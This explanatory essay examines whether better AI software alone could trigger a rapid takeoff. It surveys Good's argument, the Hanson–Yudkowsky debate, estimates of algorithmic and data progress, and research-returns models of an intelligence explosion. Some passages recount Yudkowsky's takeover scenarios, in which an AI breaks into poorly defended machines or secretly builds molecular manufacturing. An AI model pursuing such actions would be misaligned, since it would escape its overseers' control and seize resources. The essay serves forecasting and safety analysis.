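# Can Better Designs Alone Cause a Rapid Takeoff in AI Capability?

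## What would it mean for better designs alone to cause a takeoff?

In AI, a takeoff is the period in which systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have argued for more than sixty years about whether a takeoff will happen and whether it would last days, years or decades. One possible cause is that AI systems take over the work of designing AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for a speed-up of this sort that packs years of progress into months or less. They focus mostly on a version caused by better software alone, running on roughly the computers that already exist.

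The opposing view is that a design for a better chip or robot changes nothing until somebody builds it, pays for it and puts it to use, which takes time.

### Software, chips and more chips

An AI company can increase its AI capability by writing better software, buying better chips, or buying more of the same chips. Software here includes algorithms, training data, training methods and the tools researchers use. Better chips do more calculations per second or per dollar. Buying better chips or more chips increases compute, the number of calculations available for training, testing or running AI. Better software gets more capability from the same compute.

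Researchers use a quantity called effective compute to put hardware and software on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. Suppose a company trained a model last year with 100 units of compute. This year, with cleaner data and a better training method, it can reach the same capability with 25 units, so the efficiency gain is 4. If the company uses 100 units with the new methods, its effective compute is 4 × 100 = 400, and the model should be about as capable as one trained the old way with four times the compute. If the company also doubles its compute, its effective compute is 4 × 200 = 800.

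Effective compute measures what went into a model, so having four times as much does not make a model four times as clever. The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally, but Epoch AI warns that some methods help large runs more. It also leaves out the compute needed to run a trained model. This matters a lot for takeoff, because software that halves that compute lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

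Economists make a similar distinction for technology in general. Some improvements reach all the equipment already in place, as when a better timetable immediately gets more journeys from every locomotive a railway has. Others, which economists call "embodied", come only with new equipment, such as a better locomotive, so they spread only as fast as owners replace what they have. If a firm replaces a fifth of its chips each year with a new model twice as fast, its computing power rises by 20 percent after one year and doubles after five. A software change that doubles efficiency could reach every chip within days.

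One reason to worry about software in particular, according to Chan and colleagues, is that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A new training method still helps only after somebody trains a model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. But three months is short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory.

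Better designs alone can cause a takeoff only if they run on equipment already in place. A chip layout is also a design, but if an AI system drew up a brilliant one, nobody's computers would be any faster until the chips were made and installed.

### Capability, production and output

Arguments about takeoff often mix three claims that need different evidence. The capability claim is that AI systems could improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed amount of hardware. The production claim is that the physical means of making things (chip factories, power stations, robots, mines) could start to multiply faster. The output claim is that the whole economy could grow much faster than it does now.

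The capability claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose effective compute rises a hundredfold in a year in unchanged data centres, and a product takes two years to design and eight to build, test and approve. If AI cuts the design work to a single day, the product still takes eight years to reach the market, about a fifth less than before. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is likely enough to deserve urgent preparation, but they write that even AI systems that beat people at everything may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. AI might also shorten those eight years, by running the factory better or by predicting test results, but that does not follow from a hundredfold gain in effective compute.

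Production could also accelerate for some time without much effect on total output. Suppose robots that build robots start at a tenth of one percent of the economy and double every year. In the first year they add a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in the national accounts. After five years they amount to about 3 percent of the economy's initial size.

Conversely, economic output could explode without any mind becoming smarter than a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for a fast takeoff since the 2000s, makes this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) using a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky describes it, computers in the model run emulations, or working copies, of scanned human brains, so money spent on computers buys skilled labour. The world economy ends up doubling every few months because workers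 become cheap to copy, even though none of them is smarter than a human.

### I. J. Good's argument

In the speculative essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, supposed that engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If they managed that, he thought, they could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and then of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He thought an "explosive" development of science would follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

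Good did not separate better design, which makes a machine "more economical", from more hardware, which makes it "larger". He also granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

The most widely cited version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough". Many who quote Good cut that condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper keep it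 in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Everything up to "could design better machines" follows more or less from the definition, but the explosion does not. Suppose machine A designs a successor that is 10 percent better than A. The successor finds the next improvement harder and adds only 5 percent of A's ability, the one after that adds 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than 20 percent better than A. If each machine instead improves on its predecessor by the same 10 percent, ability doubles about every seven rounds. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink much from round to round, and that the rounds be short or keep getting shorter.

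The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, the claim that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky quotes this as the central question, and nobody has shown that it holds. Much of the later work on returns to research effort is in effect an attempt to measure something close to it. Good also doesn't say how long each round takes or whether the next machine needs new chips. Because he started from a machine that already beats people at everything, he had no reason to discuss the period in which AI does part of the research and people do the rest.

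### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that missing step in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange and some later pieces. "Foom" was their word for an AI system that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky expected the increase to be fast and local. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, though he later wrote that an increase lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. He used "local" to mean that one AI system, inside one project, would outpace everything else in the world.

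Yudkowsky's main reason was that all human progress has come from the same brain. People invented farming, writing, science and computers, and each invention made further inventions easier, but none of them let anybody redesign the brain itself. An AI system that could rewrite its own algorithms would be improving the thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received goes 10, 20, 30, which is the straight line *y* = *mt*. If the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated, *dy*/*dt* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). He thought human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially with the brain held constant. If the results also improved the brain, he thought the only likely outcomes were that the process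 stalls or grows explosively. Anything gentler would require diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, which he called flying through the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He did not think one could solve equations like these for a real AI system, and he kept to qualitative predictions.

Some self-improvement does stall, and he gave two examples. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself, but it speeds up only once, by perhaps 50 percent. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself and then stalled.

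Yudkowsky expected a future system to do better partly because of how human brains evolved. The human brain is only about three times the size one would expect in a primate of our build, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He inferred that the search for better brains had not hit sharply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. He also pointed to hardware speed, since neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 already ran at two billion cycles a second. He concluded that computers had far more power than anyone knew how to use, and that once AI systems could really improve themselves, they would do so "to near the limits of their current hardware". This is nearly the modern form of the capability claim, although in some of his scenarios the system also rents a bigger cloud or breaks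 into poorly defended machines on the internet. Those steps increase the project's share of the world's chips without increasing the total.

The evidence from evolution only weakly supports such a large conclusion. Evolution worked by blind selection over millions of years and reached only the human level, so its record doesn't show how hard it is for engineers to improve software past that level. Yudkowsky himself called this kind of biological analogy "always fraught". The gap between neurons and processors shows that there may be room for improvement, but it doesn't show that people or machines can find the improvements quickly.

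By 2013 he had recast the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gets back when it spends thinking on improving itself. He explained it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, but its neutron count took two minutes to double because the growth depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late. With the same *k* from immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

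Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy, and uranium proves nothing about AI. But the arithmetic does show that delay can matter as much as the size of the return. He sketched three cases:

- With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle". Each equal step forward costs several times more effort than the last, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
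- With *k* just above 1 there is "combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a sliver of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- With prompt *k* well above 1 there is an "explosion". The system reinvests its gains on short timescales, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

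He did not claim to know the value of *k*. The paper ends by posing it as an open problem.

The explosion case eventually extends to physical production. Yudkowsky imagined the system emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and using the proteins to build molecular factories. He needed a fast method like this because he accepted that ordinary manufacturing is slow. In a 2008 post, he wrote that a laboratory result showing a 50 percent better computer component is just another news item as long as selling the component requires a new factory. His capability claim therefore relies on software and existing chips, while his production claim relies on a molecular technology that did not exist. A reader can find the capability claim plausible while giving the production claim very little weight.

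### Hanson's reply

Hanson had opened the exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in secret, use the better tools to improve them again, and then suddenly emerge to take over most industries. He asked what would make an investor believe this. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that tools need both a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. He had made the broader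 point two years earlier, in Cato Unbound's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (2006), that most of the innovations that matter for growth are tiny changes.

Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart case by arguing that if a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5 percent. The other 99 percent comes from outside, at a pace the team doesn't affect. Engelbart could not improve Intel's chips or the electricity supply. An AI system that did all of its own research would get the full 50 percent speedup. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what share of its inputs a project can produce and improve for itself, which neither side could measure in 2008.

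Hanson thought that share would stay small, partly because minds depend on content. He defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had spent years entering common-sense facts by hand. He also found plausible the lesson Lenat drew from Eurisko, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If knowledge matters more than architecture, no single redesign will cause a takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that nearly everything in Cyc was fake knowledge, words with no understanding behind them. He held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that a well-designed mind would need little data.

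Both men were partly wrong. Today's systems did not come from hand-entered facts, but they did need a lot of data. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress has relied heavily on internet text and on demonstrations by experts. Hanson was closer to right about the importance of content, but his conclusion about locality does not follow so easily, because a company can train one model on the writing of millions of people and then have that content in-house.

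In a 2010 post that the book reprints, Hanson compared minds to cities. New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how its parts fit together, and nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities that makes a new one vastly better overnight. Cities work well because people got many details right, and he expected minds to improve the same way. The comparison captures his intuition well, but it is weaker as evidence because a company can copy software, change one part and test the result in an afternoon, and nobody can do that with a city.

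He also thought futurists underrate how much advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others. In his view, small isolated groups, however capable they become, stay far behind groups that trade. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects would find trade difficult because each would be built differently and could not use another's improvements without adapting them.

Hanson made a fairly narrow point about physical equipment. He wrote that manufacturers rely on expensive skilled labour and often do not know exactly how they achieve the quality they do. The less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI system to secretly build the equipment it would need to take over the world. This is an objection to a secret takeover. Difficulty in manufacturing would not stop software from improving quickly on existing chips, and Hanson did not claim that it would. He also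 did not argue in these posts that AI must spread through the economy before it can advance. His remark about communities of users concerns where useful ideas come from.

Hanson's objection to the mathematics bears most directly on the capability claim. He argued that equations easily go to infinity if they include only two things that speed each other up. In real economies dozens of factors affect one another, including diminishing returns, and the result has usually been steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. For a foom, the loop would have to be much stronger than all the "contrary muting effects". Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required AI capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He had in mind some years of work to bring a system to the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of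 magnitude before it had molecular technology, and more after that. Yudkowsky also argued that human thinking has many visible flaws, so a machine could pass us just by correcting them. Hanson replied that seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not mean you know how to make a car.

Hanson still expects fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay by a critic, quotes a later post in which he expects the world economy, which now doubles roughly every fifteen years, to go through a transition of about a decade some time in the next few centuries and then double every few months or faster. But he doubts that one small group could leave everyone else behind. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* reproduces another passage, in which he wrote that this would take innovation far "lumpier" than anything in the history of tools, computers or AI.

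In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson argues against a scenario in which a small team, with tiny resources by global standards, finds one big innovation in software architecture. That scenario has since changed. According to Chan and colleagues, the companies now trying to automate AI research are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run an AI workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers. Instead of needing one great insight, a workforce of that size could produce Hanson's thousands of small ones inside one company, except for those that depend on outside users, new chips, or more experiments than the existing chips can run.

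## How much recent AI progress came from better designs rather than more hardware?

AI companies have improved their software and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so how much each contributed has to be estimated. The split matters for the capability claim because a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have to rely on better software alone. If bigger training runs produced nearly all the past gains, better software has never achieved much by itself.

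Researchers usually ask how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. They often call this reduction "algorithmic progress", but "software progress" is more accurate because it also includes gains from better data.

### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method tracks the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A researcher picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and plots their training compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly rate at which the required compute falls.

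MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates catch-up progress of 16 to 60 times a year. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) Catch-up progress is the rate at which later developers reduce the compute needed to reach an existing capability. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can train a small model on a larger model's answers.

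Few models score close to any given level, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Epoch AI sets such cases aside as obvious outliers, but less extreme distortions are harder to spot. For example, if the first model to reach a score used its compute inefficiently, the next few will look like breakthroughs.

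The second method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had achieved on 38 tests. They put the models and the tests on one scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 percent. Then they related capability to compute with the equation

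*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the software. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

To find *k*, they needed models that differed only in compute. They used three families of four Llama models each, because Meta trained every model in a family with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

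The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, software alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little more than half of the total gain. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so software's share could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine tenths.

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was about tenfold a year once all training is counted, with an 80 percent chance that the true number is between 2 and 50, though he said this guess could easily change. Ho also led a 2024 paper that estimated the rate at threefold a year for models from 2012 to 2023. The threefold, sixfold and tenfold figures are therefore not independent evidence of fast progress.

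### Why the ranges are so wide

Much of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from *k*. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and software progress of about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20 times a year. A lower *k* means that extra compute adds less capability, so software must have produced more of the observed improvement. Because *k* sits inside an exponential, a modest error in it causes a large error in the estimate. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs from the other two families. They are suspicious of the result but found no strong reason to discard it.

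The data are also poor. Companies often keep training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate it. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and developers sometimes tune a model to do well on them without improving it as much at other work. Ho's 2024 model also assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

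None of the estimates fully captures post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and teaches it to reason, write code or follow instructions. Ho and a colleague separately estimated that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. These models also cost much more to run, and a comparison based on training compute doesn't include that cost.

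The range of 2 to 50 for yearly software gains narrows somewhat when converted into a share of progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, roughly its recent pace for notable models. Gains from compute and software multiply, so each one's share of the growth in effective compute is calculated from its logarithm. A twofold yearly software gain would account for a third of that growth, a tenfold gain for a bit over 60 percent, and a fiftyfold gain for just under three quarters. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess, that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest.

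### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed some of its training compute, which outsiders had usually overestimated. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. (Ten thousand chips that each do 10^15 operations a second would need almost four months to do 10^26.)

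If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, their estimates of the yearly rate would still be right, because the error cancels. If they overestimated compute more for newer models, they missed some of the software progress.

The disclosed totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the year's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Anthropic may also be unusual. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

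Kaplan also wrote that compute still matters greatly for AI research, and McCandlish agreed. This can be true even if training runs are modest, because the compute used to train a finished model doesn't include the compute used for the failed experiments that led to its recipe, or for the larger models that may have generated some of its training data. A company could keep its final training runs the same size and still need far more chips every year.

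Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. These figures suggest that the later gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from using more of the same one. Pretraining has also kept improving, and at OpenAI the improvement sped up in 2026.

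### An old idea can look like new progress

The yearly rates given so far depend on the assumption, built into effective compute, that a software improvement helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs side by side.

The team trained the new design, the transformer, and the old one, the LSTM, on the same web text at many sizes. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM is a network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformers were tiny by current standards, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). According to Epoch AI, the experiments ranged from 10^13 to 10^18 operations,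 with the LSTMs staying below 10^17.

According to the paper's first version, an LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as many operations to match a transformer that used 10^15, and 26 times as many to match one that used 3×10^16. In the revised version, the figures are 7.9 and 29 times at about the same two operation counts.

The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. The team measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. The remainder fell as *C*^(−0.093) for the transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where *C* is now training compute. The transformer's advantage, measured by how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss, therefore grows as *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

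Suppose a company trains a transformer with 10^15 operations, does no research, and some years later trains the same 2017 design with 3×10^16. An analyst who compares each model with the LSTM that would match it records an efficiency gain of 6.3 for the first model and 26 for the second. The analyst's graph shows software getting four times better, but the increase came entirely from the extra compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

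Whether this effect appears can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all add mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The series appears to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, with no yearly gain.

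How much of the real record could this explain? When Epoch AI extended the first version's lines to 10^23 operations, the total gain came to more than 20,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues, in their revision, stop at 1.3×10^22 operations, about the level of notable models in 2023, and arrive at 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers supplies 352 of that. Another 3.7 comes from correcting a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. The old rule came from a 2020 paper by the same Jared Kaplan. It implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 correction raised both by the same factor, roughly 3.2, and the old mistake costs more the larger the training run. Everything else they counted adds a factor of only 2.6. (The three factors multiply to the total, give or take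 rounding.)

The smaller inventions contributed surprisingly little. The team took a modern transformer and put back the 2017 versions of its parts one at a time, and most changes reduced efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Based on the product of the separate results, a modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM on these small runs, but the measured figure was 7.9.

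The extrapolation is a weak basis for exact numbers because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, and the measured loss at 10^16 operations stayed the same, the total of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Still, the direction of the effect seems fairly secure, because an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do.

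Part of the measured "software" progress would therefore have stopped if training runs had stopped growing, so a historical rate of software progress can't be applied directly to fixed hardware. In the example, a company that had stayed at 10^15 operations would have kept its 6.3-fold advantage and never reached 26-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one can use this fact to argue for or against a software intelligence explosion.

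### Better data as a rival explanation

AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a different explanation for why progress looks so fast when designs have changed so little, which is that the training data has improved. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned from mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection that included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to what the tests measure.

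Millidge also pointed to how much AI developers were spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply them with labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers were also paying doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and buying copies of real websites for AI agents to practise on. Millidge said he was arguing from experience and had no detailed evidence, but he proposed testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

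In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of newer text and newer training recipes at small scale. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, combined them, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Much of the improvement in the text came from better filtering, for instance with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

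The 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than their product of about 44. When Patel and Han changed both the text and the recipe, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach's team found the same kind of overlap among changes to the transformer.

There are good reasons not to apply the three-to-one ratio to the largest models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can absorb a great deal of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave too little to train it on. The ratio also depends on the test used, which combined ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Training on a 2020 collection rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code gave worse results on this test than training on plain web pages from 2019, but a programming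 test might well have reversed that order. Patel and Han also think that much of the work on model design shouldn't be judged by efficiency, because its main value was to let developers use far more compute without the training run failing.

### What each explanation fails to fit

Scale cannot easily explain progress in cases where compute hardly grew. Ho noted for Epoch AI that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thought better data explained more easily. A clearer case in his review is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does substantially better on a broad multiple-choice exam. That improvement implies software progress of about 2 to 5 times a year. Because both models are transformers trained with similar compute, a growing advantage over LSTMs cannot account for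 the difference. Kaplan's report of frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations supports the same conclusion. Even if the extrapolation is accepted, it gives only a little over twofold progress a year, far short of Ho's tenfold.

Data quality can't explain the gap between transformers and LSTMs, because Gundlach's team trained both on the same text. Some researchers also tried to exclude synthetic data and models that had learned from larger ones, and they still found very fast progress. The combined gain in Patel and Han's experiment was 1.57 times a year, which is even further from tenfold than the extrapolation is.

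The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Gundlach's team measured how well models predict a fixed body of web text, and training on thousands of worked mathematics problems does little to improve that score. Patel and Han measured exam answers, which such training can improve a great deal. Neither experiment included reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains of the past two years. The explanations are also compatible, since better data could make a model improve faster as compute grows.

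If better data produced much of the progress, the gains still count as software, but some ways of improving data would continue better than others without more hardware. AI systems could test thousands of filters on existing chips, but filtering a fixed archive can only improve the data so much, and most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages. Hiring experts to write answers takes money and human time.

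Training a small model on a larger one's output saves compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of Google's BERT model with about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Epoch AI observes that the technique reduces the compute needed for an existing level of ability but doesn't let a developer reach a higher one. It would help a company run many more AI researchers on the chips it has, but developers would still need another way to make the best of them smarter.

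## Can AI research keep accelerating as ideas get harder to find?

Human researchers produced nearly all past gains in AI software, and their numbers grew quickly during that time. Some of the easiest gains are now gone. For example, a company can remove the duplicate pages from its training data only once. If AI systems take over the research, better software will supply more researchers, but each improvement will probably take more research than the last. Progress will speed up only if the supply of research grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

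### The research equation

Most work on this problem uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

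(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *A*^(−β) · *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software quality doubles, the same researchers improve it at half the previous rate. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

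If β is above 0 and the number of researchers is fixed, growth keeps slowing. The growth rate stays constant only if *E*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, which means *A* rises in proportion to *E*^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β, called *r* or the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the software quality means twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

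(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *k*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ equals β, growth stays at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates only when *r* is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising until *A* becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equation must stop being true before that date.

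Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the example, a set of chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers each doubling takes.

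| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the explosion row, each doubling takes 50 percent more papers than the one before, but twice as many researchers are writing them, so the doubling takes 75 percent as long. The doubling times never add up to more than 8 months, however many doublings there are. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

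A fizzle can still be fast for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make the software about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Forethought guesses that this is similar to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

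### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the equation, which makes *r* about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

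For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is about 500 times better than at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

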